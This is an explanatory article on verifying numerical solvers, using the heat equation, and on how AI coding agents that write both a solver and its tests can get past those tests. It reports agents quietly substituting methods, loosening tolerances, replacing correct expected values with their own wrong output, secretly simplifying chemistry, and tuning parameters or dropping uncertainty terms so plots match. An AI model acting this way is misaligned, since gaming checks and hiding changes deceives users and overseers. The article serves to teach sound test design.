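# Verification tests written by the AI agent that wrote the numerical solver

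## Solvers, convergence tests and the agent that writes both

A solver is a program that computes an approximate solution of a differential equation. Weather forecasts and crash simulations use solvers. Most practical problems have no exact solution that can be worked out by hand for comparison, so engineers judge a solver largely by its tests. Coding agents now write some of these programs. These agents are language models that use tools to write, run and revise code with little step-by-step direction. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes systems that turn a plain-language request into a working solver and then revise it in response to error messages and convergence behaviour. The same agent can also write the tests. If it used a simpler method than the user asked for, its tests may confirm the simpler method, and the user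 sees a program that passes every test.

Suppose a user asks an agent to solve the heat equation

u_t = u_xx + s

with the Crank–Nicolson method. Here u(x, t) is the temperature at position x along a rod and at time t, the subscripts stand for derivatives, and s is a source, meaning heat that something adds along the rod. Crank–Nicolson is a way of stepping the temperature forward in time, and it is second order (the term gets its definition below). The agent comes back with a solver and a suite of passing tests. But the solver uses backward Euler, a simpler time-stepping method that is only first order. The program runs, the temperatures look reasonable, and the agent's summary does not mention the change. Backward Euler is then a substituted method: a numerical method that the agent delivers in place of the requested one, without saying so.

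### From the equation to a program

A computer cannot store a temperature for every point of the rod at every instant, so the solver keeps temperatures only at points Δx apart and at times Δt apart. The points form the mesh, and Δx and Δt are the step sizes. Discretisation means replacing the derivatives in the equation with differences between these stored values. The derivative u_t is the limit of [u(t + Δt) − u(t)] / Δt as Δt goes to zero, and the solver uses the same quotient with a small nonzero Δt. It similarly replaces u_xx with [u(x − Δx) − 2u(x) + u(x + Δx)] / Δx².

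That leaves one choice, which is the time at which to evaluate the right-hand side of the equation. Write F(t) for the discretised u_xx + s at time t. The two methods are then

Backward Euler: [u(t + Δt) − u(t)] / Δt = F(t + Δt)

Crank–Nicolson: [u(t + Δt) − u(t)] / Δt = ½ [F(t) + F(t + Δt)]

Both schemes have unknown temperatures on both sides, so the solver must solve a system of linear equations at every step. *Finite-Difference Approximations to the Heat Equation* (Recktenwald, 2004) gives working programs for each and notes that Crank–Nicolson is not significantly harder to implement. The two systems have the same form with different coefficients, so someone skimming the code could easily miss which scheme it uses.

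Taking the average improves accuracy. The quotient on the left is the slope of a straight line between two points on the temperature curve, which matches the curve's slope halfway between them much better than at either end. In a Taylor expansion, the mismatch at the end point is about (Δt/2) u_tt, while at the midpoint this term cancels and the remainder is proportional to Δt². Backward Euler evaluates F at the end point, so its time error shrinks like Δt. Crank–Nicolson averages F at the two ends, which approximates its value at the midpoint, so its time error shrinks like Δt².

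### Error and order of accuracy

Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* defines the discretisation error as the difference between the numerical solution and the exact solution of the original differential equation. The error varies from point to point, so testers usually reduce it to one number, such as the largest error on the mesh or the square root of the integrated squared error.

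We write e_h for this number when the step size is h. For a working method and small enough steps, e_h ≈ C h^p, where C is a constant that depends on the problem and p is the order of accuracy. Halving h halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order one. In the heat example, h is the time step Δt, and the tester keeps Δx small enough that the error from the spatial mesh is negligible.

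Theory predicts an order for each method, which Roy calls the formal order. The observed order is the value of p that a tester computes from the errors of actual runs. To get it, run the solver with step h and again with step h/2, and divide the two errors. The constant C cancels and leaves e_h / e_{h/2} ≈ 2^p. Taking logarithms gives

p = log(e_h / e_{h/2}) / log 2

An error ratio of 2 means p = 1, and a ratio of 4 means p = 2.

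Two runs always give an observed order p, but it is meaningful only if the step sizes are small enough for the leading error term to dominate. Roy calls this the asymptotic range. Suppose a first-order method has error h + 20h². At h = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the errors are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. The first pair gives p = 1.74, which a reader might round to 2. The second pair gives 1.58, and p keeps falling towards 1 as the steps shrink. Two step sizes can't reveal this drift, so a convergence study uses at least three. Roy tested two second-order flow codes on five meshes, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. The observed order of one settled at 2. The other seemed to approach a value slightly above 2, and Roy remarked that further refinement would probably give a clearer answer.

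As the steps get very small, the computer's rounding error eventually exceeds the discretisation error under study. Roy's rule of thumb is that rounding error, and any error from stopping an iterative calculation early, should be at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error.

### Where the exact answer comes from

All of these calculations need an exact solution. The plain heat equation has a textbook one. With no source, zero temperature at both ends of a rod of length 1, and a starting temperature of sin(πx), the solution is e^(−π²t) sin(πx). Harder equations have few exact solutions, and those often involve drastic simplification. Roy's example is Couette flow, the flow between two parallel plates when one moves. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so its second derivative is zero, which makes the term for friction within the fluid zero too. A code could have the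 wrong coefficient on that term and still match the exact solution.

The method of manufactured solutions gets around the shortage by working backwards. FESTIM's *Methods*, a page from the verification report of a simulation code, sets it beside the older method of exact solutions: instead of solving the equation, the tester picks a solution and then works out which source term makes it true. For the heat equation, pick

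u = e^(−t) sin(πx)

Differentiating once in time gives u_t = −e^(−t) sin(πx). Differentiating twice in space gives u_xx = −π² e^(−t) sin(πx). The equation requires s = u_t − u_xx, so

s = (π² − 1) e^(−t) sin(πx)

The tester gives the solver this s, a starting temperature of sin(πx) and zero temperature at both ends. The starting and end temperatures follow from the chosen formula. The exact answer at every later time is known because the tester chose it. No real rod needs to behave this way, and Roy adds that physical realism is often not even desirable here, since the exercise concerns only the mathematics.

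For the formula, Roy recommends smooth functions, such as sines and exponentials, none of whose derivatives vanish. The US National Energy Technology Laboratory's *MMS Procedure Overview* adds that the terms should be of similar size, so that no single term skews the result. The example above is not ideal in this respect because its u_xx is about ten times as large as its u_t. A faster decay, such as e^(−5t), would bring the two closer in size.

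This work belongs to code verification, which checks that a program solves its stated equations correctly. Validation checks whether those equations describe reality, and it requires experimental data. The agent in the example has not checked what concerns the user, which is whether the program uses the requested method. A bug-free backward Euler program solves the heat equation, and its error goes to zero as the steps shrink, so only a test of the method itself can show that nobody requested backward Euler.

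### What each kind of test needs from outside the code

Roy ranks the criteria for code verification from least to most rigorous: expert judgement of the output, a check that the error is small, a check that the error shrinks as the steps shrink, and a check that it shrinks at the expected rate. People call both of the last two a "convergence test", but backward Euler passes only the first of them here, because it is a first-order method and the user's request calls for order 2. A convergence test that can distinguish backward Euler from a second-order method needs an exact solution and the expected order, both from outside the code.

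A benchmark test compares the solver's output with a published value, called the reference answer, such as the temperature at the middle of the rod at time 1. The test also has a tolerance, the largest discrepancy it accepts. Backward Euler passes whenever its error at the chosen step size is smaller than the tolerance. The reference answer must also be accurate. Cox, in *Solid Mechanics Code Verification*, reports that tests of Sandia's structural code against inexact reference solutions often showed poor convergence that a reader could wrongly blame on the code. The *Introduction* to the manual for Nalu, a fluid flow code, does not count benchmark comparisons as rigorous, because solutions from other codes contain their own errors.

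A regression test catches unintended changes by comparing current output with output that the developers stored from an earlier version. Its only outside basis for correctness is somebody's earlier decision that the stored output was right. If the first version of the solver used backward Euler, the stored output reflects that method, and the test may well fail when a developer later puts in the Crank–Nicolson method that the user wanted.

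Other tests check a general property of the solution. If the starting temperature and the source are symmetric about the middle of the rod, the temperature must stay symmetric. If the ends are insulated and there is no source, the total heat must stay constant. These checks are easy to write because they need only a little outside knowledge of physics and no reference answer. They are weak evidence, though, because many wrong programs share the property. Backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson both pass the two checks above. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a case from structural mechanics in which the model GLM-5.2 had to write a program for the vibration of a three-dimensional solid. It treated the symmetry of a matrix, the correct response to rigid motion and one check on a unit cube as confirmation that its formulas were right. The program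 then failed an independent test on a distorted mesh.

### Why the author of the test matters

Whoever writes a test chooses the reference it checks the solver against. The request specifies Crank–Nicolson, so the expected order is 2. When the agent writes both the solver and the test, both depend on its reading of the request. If it takes the request to mean "some implicit method" and writes backward Euler, it may also write a test that expects order 1. The solver will then pass, with an observed order very close to 1 on every pair of meshes. Such a test is self-confirming, meaning that its reference answer or pass condition shares the solver's error, so that error cannot make it fail.

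Human programmers who test their own work run the same risk, and numerical analysts knew a version of it long before language models. Roy warns against verifying one code by comparing it with another, partly because new codes often build on older algorithms, so both can contain the same systematic error. An agent's solver and tests are even more closely related, because one model writes both in one session from one prompt. The agent also tends to revise its code until the tests pass, so a mistaken test can lead it to introduce the same mistake into a correct solver.

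A test can become useless in this sense through omission, shared error or loosening. Hamdi and colleagues found all three among the wrong programs that agents submitted in their experiment, most often omission. In their published examples, the agents got a formula or a parameter wrong, but none swapped one named method for another. No published study appears to measure method substitution and self-written tests together, so these cases are the closest available evidence.

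Omission means that the tests never check for the difference between the right program and the wrong one. For the heat equation, the suite might check symmetry and that the error shrinks, but never compute the order of convergence. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the same vibration task as GLM-5.2, tested its program only on a cube aligned with the axes. Every test passed, but the program failed on a distorted mesh.

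A test becomes self-confirming when it shares an error with the program it checks. In Hamdi and colleagues' example, the model Kimi K3 had to compute the stress in a metal that grows stronger as it deforms permanently. It misinterpreted one material parameter in both the program and the tests' expected results. Its own tests passed, but four of the five independent checks failed.

A loosened test is a working test whose tolerance, reference answer or pass condition the author relaxed to let a discrepancy through. Suppose the agent's first draft requires an observed order between 1.9 and 2.1. The run gives 1.02, and the agent lowers the minimum to 0.9 with a comment that the mesh is coarse. Kimi K3 did something similar on a related metal task when it replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own incorrect output, and left the program unchanged. A tolerance can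 also be too wide from the start, with the same effect. GPT-5.6 Luna once set a tolerance larger than the displacement being checked, so a program that returned zero would have passed.

An agent can do all of this without intending to deceive. It can leave out a test because it did not think of it, and a misreading is an honest mistake. Changing a test so that the solver passes can also be innocent, because first drafts of tests do contain wrong expected values and tolerances too tight for ordinary rounding error. Such a change is a repair rather than a loosening if the agent has a reason for it that does not depend on the solver's output.

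The routes leave different traces. Loosening shows up in the edit history, if someone kept it. A reader can spot an omission by comparing the list of tests with the original request. A shared error is harder to find because the suite can look complete and its edit history can show nothing wrong. More tests from the same agent may not help, because the agent can repeat its misreading in each new reference answer. Finding the error takes a reference answer, or an expected order of convergence, that someone worked out from the request without relying on the agent's interpretation.

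## How a convergence test can pass for the wrong method

Small calculations show how backward Euler can pass a convergence test meant for Crank–Nicolson. The simplest one needs no rod and no mesh, only a single quantity that decays at a rate equal to its own size:

u′ = −u, u(0) = 1

The prime stands for the time derivative, and the exact value at t = 1 is e^(−1), about 0.3679. The same thing happens with the heat equation, because a sine-shaped temperature profile with no source also decays this way, but at a different rate.

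For this equation each method reduces to one multiplication per step. Backward Euler multiplies u by 1/(1 + h), where h is the step size, and Crank–Nicolson multiplies it by (1 − h/2)/(1 + h/2). The errors at t = 1 are:

| Steps | Backward Euler error | Observed order | Crank–Nicolson error | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01766 | | 0.000307 | |
| 20 | 0.00901 | 0.97 | 0.0000767 | 2.00 |
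| 40 | 0.00455 | 0.99 | 0.0000192 | 2.00 |

### Conditions that both methods meet

Suppose the user asks for a second-order method and the agent writes three tests for its solver. The error with 10 steps must be below 0.02, the error must fall when the step is halved, and the observed order must be above 0.9. Backward Euler, which is first-order, passes all three, and so does Crank–Nicolson, which is second-order, so the tests can't show which of the two the program uses. A reviewer might not object to any of the thresholds, because requiring an order above 0.9 is normal when testing a first-order method.

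A tighter tolerance helps only if the tester also limits the number of steps. For small h, backward Euler's error is about h/(2e) and Crank–Nicolson's is about h²/(12e). To get the error below 0.001, backward Euler needs 184 steps and Crank–Nicolson needs 6. Backward Euler therefore passes a benchmark test with a tolerance of 0.001 and 200 steps, and the user runs about thirty times as many steps as Crank–Nicolson, the requested method, needs.

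A convergence test can catch the wrong method if it takes the expected order from the request and sets limits on both sides of it for the finest pairs of runs, say 1.9 and 2.1 for a second-order method. The upper limit matters because coarse steps can give a high order by accident. *Verifying Numerical Convergence Rates*, a set of notes from the Swedish technical university KTH, integrates sin(31x) with the trapezoidal rule, a second-order method. The coarsest runs give a meaningless order of 3.89, which would pass a test that used only those runs and required at least 1.9. The next set gives no order because the ratio is negative and has no real logarithm, and the sets after that give 2.96, 2.15 and 2.03.

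An observed order near 1 doesn't prove that the program uses backward Euler, either. Suppose a program implements Crank–Nicolson correctly, but its loop runs one step too many, so it stops at t = 1.1 when set to 10 steps and at t = 1.05 when set to 20. Compared with the exact value at t = 1, its errors are 0.0353 and 0.0180, and the observed order is 0.97, the same as backward Euler's. KTH warns about a similar mistake, choosing a final time that is not a whole number of steps, and recommends setting the number of steps and computing the step size from it. Doubling the number of mesh points N when the spacing is d/(N + 1) causes a similar problem. These mistakes can make a correct method fail a correct test. An agent that sees 0.97 and lowers the threshold to 0.9 leaves the loop unfixed, and the new threshold would also let backward Euler pass.

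### The solver's own fine run as the reference

When testers lack an exact solution, they often run the solver once with very small steps and treat the result as exact. If backward Euler's 40-step run is the reference, the 10-step run differs from it by 0.01311 and the 20-step run by 0.00446. The ratio is 2.94, which gives an apparent order of 1.56. A tester who needs to tell order 1 from order 2 might well set the threshold halfway between them, at 1.5, and backward Euler, which is first-order, would then pass as a second-order method.

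The inflated order comes from the error in the reference. If the error at step h is Ch^p, the reference run at h/4 has an error of C(h/4)^p, and the test divides

C[h^p − (h/4)^p] by C[(h/2)^p − (h/4)^p]

Multiplying top and bottom by 4^p/(Ch^p) gives (4^p − 1)/(2^p − 1), which simplifies to 2^p + 1. An exact reference would give 2^p. For a first-order method, the ratio is therefore 3 instead of 2, and the apparent order is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. The 1.56 above is slightly lower because 10 steps are not quite enough for the leading error term to dominate.

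Salas and Atkins derive the same formula for fluid flow codes in *On Problems Associated with Grid Convergence of Functionals*. Their table shows a second-order method appearing to have order 2.32. If the reference run is one halving finer, the apparent order is 1.22 for a first-order method and 2.07 for a second-order one. Crank–Nicolson on the decay equation gives 2.32 with its own 40-step run as reference, so limits of 1.9 and 2.1 would reject both the right method and the wrong one. An agent might also widen the limits for this reason.

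Testing more step sizes does not necessarily expose the problem. With backward Euler's 80-step run as the reference, the apparent order is 1.19 from 10 and 20 steps and 1.57 from 20 and 40 steps. It rises because the test runs are getting closer to the reference, but the rise looks like a method approaching order 2.

The repair costs nothing, since the same three runs contain the right answer. KTH divides the differences between successive runs, and the unknown exact value cancels:

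(u_h − u_{h/2}) / (u_{h/2} − u_{h/4}) ≈ 2^p

For backward Euler, the two differences are 0.00865 and 0.00446, so the ratio is 1.94 and the order is 0.96. This ratio is always exactly 1 less than the one that uses the finest run as reference, which here is 2.94. Anyone who finds the faulty calculation in an old test report can therefore correct it without rerunning the solver, by subtracting 1 from the reported ratio and taking the base-2 logarithm.

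### Shrinking the time step too fast

A numerical solution of the heat equation uses a mesh as well as a time step. With the usual central differences in space, the error of backward Euler is roughly Ah² + BΔt, where h is now the mesh spacing and A and B are constants. For Crank–Nicolson it is roughly Ah² + B′Δt². If the tester makes Δt proportional to h², backward Euler's time error also shrinks like h², so both methods show order 2 in h.

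Programs for the heat equation often keep Δt/h² fixed as they refine the grid, because the simplest time-stepping method, which evaluates the right-hand side only at the old time, becomes unstable if Δt exceeds h²/2. Backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson are stable for any step, and a tester who keeps the ratio fixed for them hides the difference between the two methods.

A rod with no source and a starting temperature of sin(πx) makes the effect easy to calculate, because both the exact and the computed solutions keep the sine shape. These are the errors at the middle of the rod at t = 0.1, where the exact temperature is 0.3727:

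| Mesh spacing h | Backward Euler, Δt = h² | Crank–Nicolson, Δt = h² | Backward Euler, Δt = h/10 | Crank–Nicolson, Δt = h/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.0203 | 0.00273 | 0.0203 | 0.00273 |
| 1/20 | 0.00524 | 0.000738 | 0.00963 | 0.000682 |
| 1/40 | 0.00132 | 0.000188 | 0.00468 | 0.000170 |
| Observed orders | 1.96, 1.99 | 1.89, 1.97 | 1.08, 1.04 | 2.00, 2.00 |

With Δt = h², backward Euler, the wrong method, converges at a rate even closer to order 2 than the right method does, so the test passes it. The test catches the error when Δt is proportional to h, because backward Euler then drops to order 1.

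*On the Spatial and Temporal Order of Convergence of Hyperbolic PDEs* (2021) recommends refining the time step Δt and the grid spacing h together, keeping a power of Δt proportional to a power of h. The powers have to come from the method that the user requested. For Crank–Nicolson with central differences, both errors are second order, so Δt should be proportional to h. If the code instead contains backward Euler, which is first order in time, a tester who takes the powers from the code will make Δt proportional to h², and the test will pass.

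The tester can instead refine only the time step. On a coarse mesh, this fails if the tester compares the results with the exact solution, because the mesh error remains. With h = 1/10, halving Crank–Nicolson's time step from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the error from 0.00273 to 0.00295, because the time error had been cancelling part of the mesh error. One remedy is to use a mesh so fine that its error is negligible. *Introduction and verification of FEDM, an open-source FEniCS-based discharge modelling code* (2022) does this for a program that simulates electrical discharges in gases. It uses 500,000 third-order elements and finds a time order of 1.99 for a second-order method. It tests only two time steps, 5 and 4 picoseconds, which kept the running time reasonable but could not show whether the order changes with step size.

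It takes less computation to keep the mesh fixed and again use the differences between successive runs, which *On the Spatial and Temporal Order of Convergence of Hyperbolic PDEs* also describes. Every run has essentially the same mesh error, so that error cancels in the differences. On the rod with only ten intervals, time steps of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025 give an order of 0.96 for backward Euler and 2.00 for Crank–Nicolson.

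*Normal Equations and Discrete Energy Structures for High-Order Streamline Diffusion* (2026) removes the mesh error by manufacturing a solution for the discretised equations. On a mesh of just three elements, the solution is e^t W, where W is a set of prescribed values at the mesh points. The source is the time derivative of this solution plus G times the solution, where G is the matrix that represents the spatial terms in the program. This makes e^t W an exact solution of the system that the time-stepper receives, however coarse the mesh. In runs with 10 to 320 time steps, the mean order over the three finest refinements is 1.0034 for backward Euler and 1.9986 for Crank–Nicolson, so the test clearly distinguishes the two methods. However, it cannot find a mistake in G, because the source is computed from the program's own G.

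A test can also give the wrong order because of the quantity it measures. Engineers often track a single number computed as an integral, such as the drag on a body or the total heat in a rod. Salas and Atkins show that the trapezoidal rule adds its own second-order error to such an integral. When that error has the same sign as the solver's, a first-order solver appears to have a higher order than it has. In their supersonic flow example, which used a second-order scheme, the drag coefficient gave orders of 1.92, 2.73 and 4.03 and then no order, whereas two overall measures of the temperature error gave 2.03 and 1.84. They recommend measuring the error over the whole mesh whenever possible, because positive and negative errors then cannot cancel.

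### A manufactured solution that is too simple

Suppose the tester avoids all of this, makes Δt proportional to h, and picks the manufactured solution

u = (1 + t) sin(πx)

The function u = (1 + t) sin(πx) satisfies the heat equation with the source s = [1 + π²(1 + t)] sin(πx). The temperature at each point changes at a constant rate, so backward Euler's leading time error, (Δt/2)u_tt, is zero, and so are all the later terms. The only error left comes from the spatial mesh, and it is second order, as it would be with Crank–Nicolson.

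A textbook gives the same kind of solution for a good reason. Langtangen and Logg (2016), in *A Gallery of finite element solvers*, solve the heat equation in two dimensions with backward Euler and test the program on

u = 1 + x² + αy² + βt

A solver that uses backward Euler can be tested against a solution that is linear in time, because the method is exact for linear functions. On a uniform mesh, the program must then reproduce the solution to within rounding error for any step sizes, so one short run is a strict test. A wrong sign or boundary values that are one step late will usually produce an error far above rounding level. But the test is designed for cases where the method is already known to be backward Euler. A Crank–Nicolson program also passes, so an agent that copies the pattern gets a useful test of its code but no evidence about which method it implemented.

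Roy's advice to choose functions whose derivatives do not vanish takes care of this. A factor of e^(−t) or cos t in place of 1 + t is enough. There is also a sharper repair, which keeps the textbook's idea but moves it up by one degree. Crank–Nicolson is exact for solutions that are quadratic in time, and backward Euler is not. Take

u′ = −u + s, u = 1 + t²

which requires s = 1 + 2t + t². At t = 1, Crank–Nicolson has no error beyond rounding. Backward Euler has an error of 0.0614 with 10 steps and 0.0312 with 20. One run with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ separates them, and the tester does not need to calculate an order or argue about the asymptotic range. (To measure Crank–Nicolson's order of 2, however, the tester needs a solution whose third time derivative is not zero, since otherwise there is no time error to measure.)

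### A source term from the wrong equation

A manufactured solution is only as good as its source term, and the source can carry the program's mistake into the test. Consider a rod whose material conducts heat better towards one end. The user wants to solve

u_t = (k u_x)_x + s, k = 1 + x

where k is the conductivity. By the product rule, (k u_x)_x = k u_xx + k′ u_x, and k′ = 1. The agent's program computes k u_xx and omits the other term. This is a wrong equation rather than a substituted time-stepping method, but the test becomes self-confirming in the same way as one that takes its expected order from the code.

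To keep the numbers simple, let the rod reach a steady state, so that u_t = 0 and there is no time error, and manufacture the solution u = sin(πx). The requested equation and the program's equation need different sources:

Requested: s = π²(1 + x) sin(πx) − π cos(πx)

Program: s = π²(1 + x) sin(πx)

If the test uses the program's source, sin(πx) is the exact solution of the equation that the program solves. At x = 0.2, the errors with 10, 20 and 40 mesh intervals are 0.00486, 0.00121 and 0.00030, and the observed orders are 2.01 and 2.00. The program passes even though it is missing a term and the test has an exact solution, three meshes and the right expected order.

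With the source from the requested equation, the errors at the same point are 0.0588, 0.0625 and 0.0634. They rise slightly and level off at about 0.0637, 11 per cent of the exact value, so the solver would fail any sensible convergence test.

The comparison with sin(πx) matters, though. If the tester instead uses differences between successive runs, these last three results give an order of 2.01, because the program converges at the proper rate to the solution of the wrong equation. *FrFNO* (2026), which presents a neural network for fractional differential equations and checks the conventional solver behind it, makes the general point that refining the mesh establishes only "self-convergence". So the repair for an inexact reference recovers the order of the method but doesn't show whether the limit is correct.

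An agent can easily derive the source term from the wrong equation, because the quickest way to get one is to apply the program's operator to the chosen formula or copy the equation from a comment above the code. FESTIM's definition of the method rules this out, since it requires the source to come from the mathematical model and not from the program.

Langtangen and Logg show how to do this with little work in a second example, in which the conductivity depends on the solution. They write the requested equation in SymPy, a Python package for symbolic algebra, and use it to differentiate the chosen formula. The solver uses an integral form of the equation instead, so dropping a term there would not automatically drop it from the source. But the two parts are not fully independent, because both use the same definition of the conductivity, q(u) = 1 + u². If the user had asked for 1 + u⁴ and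 the programmer had misread it as 1 + u², the solver and source would agree and the test would pass.

The repair is therefore to have someone who has not looked at the program derive the source term, including every coefficient, from the text of the request. Keeping the result from the agent while it writes the code adds further protection. A second solver is another possible check. *FrFNO* combines its manufactured solutions with two independently coded discretisations that converge to the same limit, and argues that together they rule out stable convergence to a wrong solution. For a coding agent, this argument depends on the two programs being independent, since programs based on the same misreading of the request could both omit the same term.

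Sometimes a tester has good reason to use the program's own operator. The three-element test above does so to isolate the time-stepping. Similarly, *FrFNO* puts the discrete diffusion term into the source when it measures the time order, and the discrete time derivative when it measures the space order. These tests work well for narrow questions, but a suite that contains them also needs at least one test with a source from the requested equation, because a solver missing the k′ u_x term would pass all of them.

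### Two methods of the same order

Even a well-made order test measures only the order of accuracy. Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, claim that their procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order, and they used blind tests to show which kinds of mistake it cannot expose. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan, in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, put a first-order mistake into a first-order program and found that an ordinary manufactured solution did not reveal it, because the error it added shrank at the same rate as the method's own.

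The same applies to a substituted method. Suppose the agent replaces Crank–Nicolson with BDF2, a scheme that estimates the time derivative from the new value and the two before it:

[3u(t + Δt) − 4u(t) + u(t − Δt)] / (2Δt) = F(t + Δt)

BDF2 is also second order, so it passes every repaired order test so far. It even passes the sharper test with u = 1 + t², because it too is exact for quadratics. For many purposes the user might not mind getting BDF2, but they asked for a different method, and BDF2 behaves differently from the requested method where the solution changes quickly.

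A test can separate them by checking the constant C in the error Ch^p as well as p. On the decay equation, Crank–Nicolson's error is close to h²/(12e), and BDF2's is close to h²/(3e) if its first step is exact. With 10 steps, that is about 0.0003 for Crank–Nicolson and 0.0012 for BDF2. Krueger and colleagues make this check systematic by deriving the leading error of the intended scheme algebraically and comparing the program with it. In their example, the check found the first-order mistake. It requires more algebra than an order test, possibly much more for a large program with several coupled equations.

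A second signature is the way a method damps fast modes. A mode is a temperature pattern that keeps its shape while its size changes, and the heat equation makes finely rippled modes die out much faster than smooth ones. For a mode that obeys u′ = λu, with λ negative, one time step multiplies its size by

Backward Euler: 1 / (1 − λΔt)

Crank–Nicolson: (1 + λΔt/2) / (1 − λΔt/2)

When λΔt is close to zero, backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson both multiply a mode at each step by a factor close to the exact one, e^(λΔt). At λΔt = −100, backward Euler multiplies the mode by 0.0099 and almost removes it. Crank–Nicolson multiplies it by −0.96, so the mode changes sign at every step and still has 67 per cent of its amplitude after ten. BDF2 also shrinks the mode quickly, to roughly 0.07 of its size per step.

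These conditions occur in ordinary problems. Østerby's *Five Ways of Reducing the Crank-Nicolson Oscillations* solves the heat equation with a mesh spacing of 0.02 and a time step of 0.01, which makes λΔt equal to −100 for the fastest ripple on that mesh. A tester can start the solver from a temperature that alternates between +1 and −1 at neighbouring points, take a few steps, and see whether the ripple flips or vanishes. The test needs no exact solution or sequence of meshes, but λΔt must be large in magnitude, because with small time steps all the methods damp the ripple at nearly the correct rate.

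Østerby's results also suggest why an agent might replace Crank–Nicolson with backward Euler. When the starting temperature has a jump, Crank–Nicolson produces visible oscillations that may last for a long time. With a mesh spacing of 0.005, they still had an amplitude of 0.14 at t = 1, in a problem whose temperatures start between 0 and 1. An agent that sees such a plot could reasonably suspect a bug, try backward Euler, get a smooth curve and keep it. Østerby advises against this because the smooth curve has a large error unless the time step is much smaller. It is better to take one or two backward Euler steps at the start and then switch to Crank–Nicolson, which removes most of the ripple and keeps the overall order at 2. A damping test should therefore introduce its ripple after the opening steps, or a program that follows this advice will fail.

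Damping does not distinguish every pair of methods. The implicit midpoint rule, also second-order, averages the old and new temperatures as Crank–Nicolson does but evaluates the source halfway through the step. The two have the same damping factor and, without a source, give the same results on the heat equation. The quadratic solution u = 1 + t² also distinguishes these two methods. On u′ = −u + s with 10 steps, the midpoint rule has an error of about 0.0016 and Crank–Nicolson has none.

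## Reports from scientists who supervised coding agents

Scientists who gave coding agents real projects have run into several of these problems. Four accounts, published between July 2025 and July 2026, give enough detail to show what the scientist asked for, what the agent delivered and how someone noticed the difference. In all four, some of the agent's work looked right but was wrong. The scientists usually found the fault by reading the work or comparing it with something the agent had not produced.

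### A chemistry model without most of its chemistry

Christopher Rackauckas maintains SciML, a large collection of differential equation solvers and related software in the Julia language. His forum post *The use of Claude Code in SciML repos* (2025) describes what happened when he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to translate five standard benchmark problems. The problems were differential-algebraic systems, which combine differential equations with algebraic equations that the solution must satisfy at every instant. Each had a public mathematical description and an open-source Fortran implementation.

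One of the problems involves 66 chemical species in the atmosphere. The agent stopped writing the real equations after the eleventh and used what a comment in its code called "simplified generic chemistry" for species 12 to 66. Each of these species disappeared at a rate proportional to its own concentration, with one of three round numbers as the constant. Only species 13 to 20 also had a production term, so the other 47 decayed exponentially.

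As with the missing conductivity term in the rod example, comparing successive runs would not have caught this mistake. Finding it required a comparison with the document or the Fortran program. Anyone who opened the file could read about the simplification in the comment, but someone who only ran the benchmark would not have seen it.

Rackauckas told the agent to keep trying until its graph looked the same as the one in the document, and it ran for almost a week. When he checked the results, he found that two of the five problems had never come close to the originals. Two more had wrong mathematics and were too far off to be worth repairing. He accepted the fifth, a direct translation of the Fortran, after rewriting part of it.

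The same post describes a failure caused by a bad pass condition. Rackauckas had an agent go through old bug reports for the Julia language, run the example code and list the bugs that no longer occurred. Many bug reports concern code that runs but gives a wrong result. The agent ran such code, got the same wrong result, and counted it as a pass because nothing had crashed.

He then had a second agent check the list. It reported that 17 of the 18 entries it tested were correct, although it listed 21 entries under that heading. One of them stated that the function clamp! works and cited an unrelated bug report by number. The second agent had apparently tested the function without reading the bug report, so its check repeated the first agent's mistake.

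Rackauckas concluded that the agent could solve only problems fit for a first-year undergraduate. He still called it a game changer for tedious maintenance, such as tidying imports, completing documentation and finding which update had broken a test. He reposted the account on his blog that October under the title *Claude Code sucks but is still useful*.

By February 2026, Rackauckas was using agents on the solvers themselves. *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers* (Rackauckas, 2026) describes an automated account that proposes tens to hundreds of code changes a day, many of them successful. One task concerned FBDF and QNDF, two solvers related to BDF2. Both interpolated between time steps with a general-purpose formula, although the code already contained a better one for each. Rackauckas had diagnosed the problem himself, and his prompt linked to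 the better formulas, to another solver that handled interpolation properly, and to the existing tests for it. The agent therefore did not have to choose the method or decide what counted as correct. Rackauckas credits his knowledge of the code and the subject for his getting better results than newcomers who use the same tools.

### Adjusting the answer to fit the plot

An agent can also have a sound reference and adjust its answer until the two agree. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, reported this in March 2026 after supervising Claude Opus 4.5 for two weeks on a calculation in theoretical physics. The calculation was not strictly a numerical solver, since the main task was to derive formulas rather than to discretise a differential equation. Schwartz wanted to predict the distribution of the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision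 between an electron and a positron, near a kink where the standard approximations break down. He compared the results with those from EVENT2, an older program that simulates such collisions.

After three days the agent had produced a 20-page first draft, which soon looked professional, with plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that the agent had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that caused the disagreement.

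The decay equation u′ = −u shows why such a match is weak evidence that a solver is correct. With 10 steps, backward Euler's value at t = 1 is too high, but multiplying it by 0.954 makes it agree with the exact answer. A benchmark test at t = 1 would pass with almost any tolerance. With the same step size and factor, the result at t = 2 is about 5 per cent too high.

Schwartz also asked for an uncertainty band, which shows how far the prediction moves when the assumptions behind it vary, and specified three standard kinds of variation. The agent dropped one because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother. A reader could not have told the resulting plot by eye from the correct one that eventually went into the paper.

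One of the agent's checks could not fail. The full formula includes certain large corrections, and without them it must reduce to a simpler, known formula. The agent had simplified the calculation in its code to the known formula times a correction factor, so setting the factor to 1 gives the known formula whether or not the correction is right. An equivalent check for a heat equation solver would confirm that it returns the starting temperature after zero time steps, which backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson both do.

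The most serious error was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. The agent had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it, which is the closest thing in this account to a substituted method. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm that the formula was wrong. The agent then corrected it after a short instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles.

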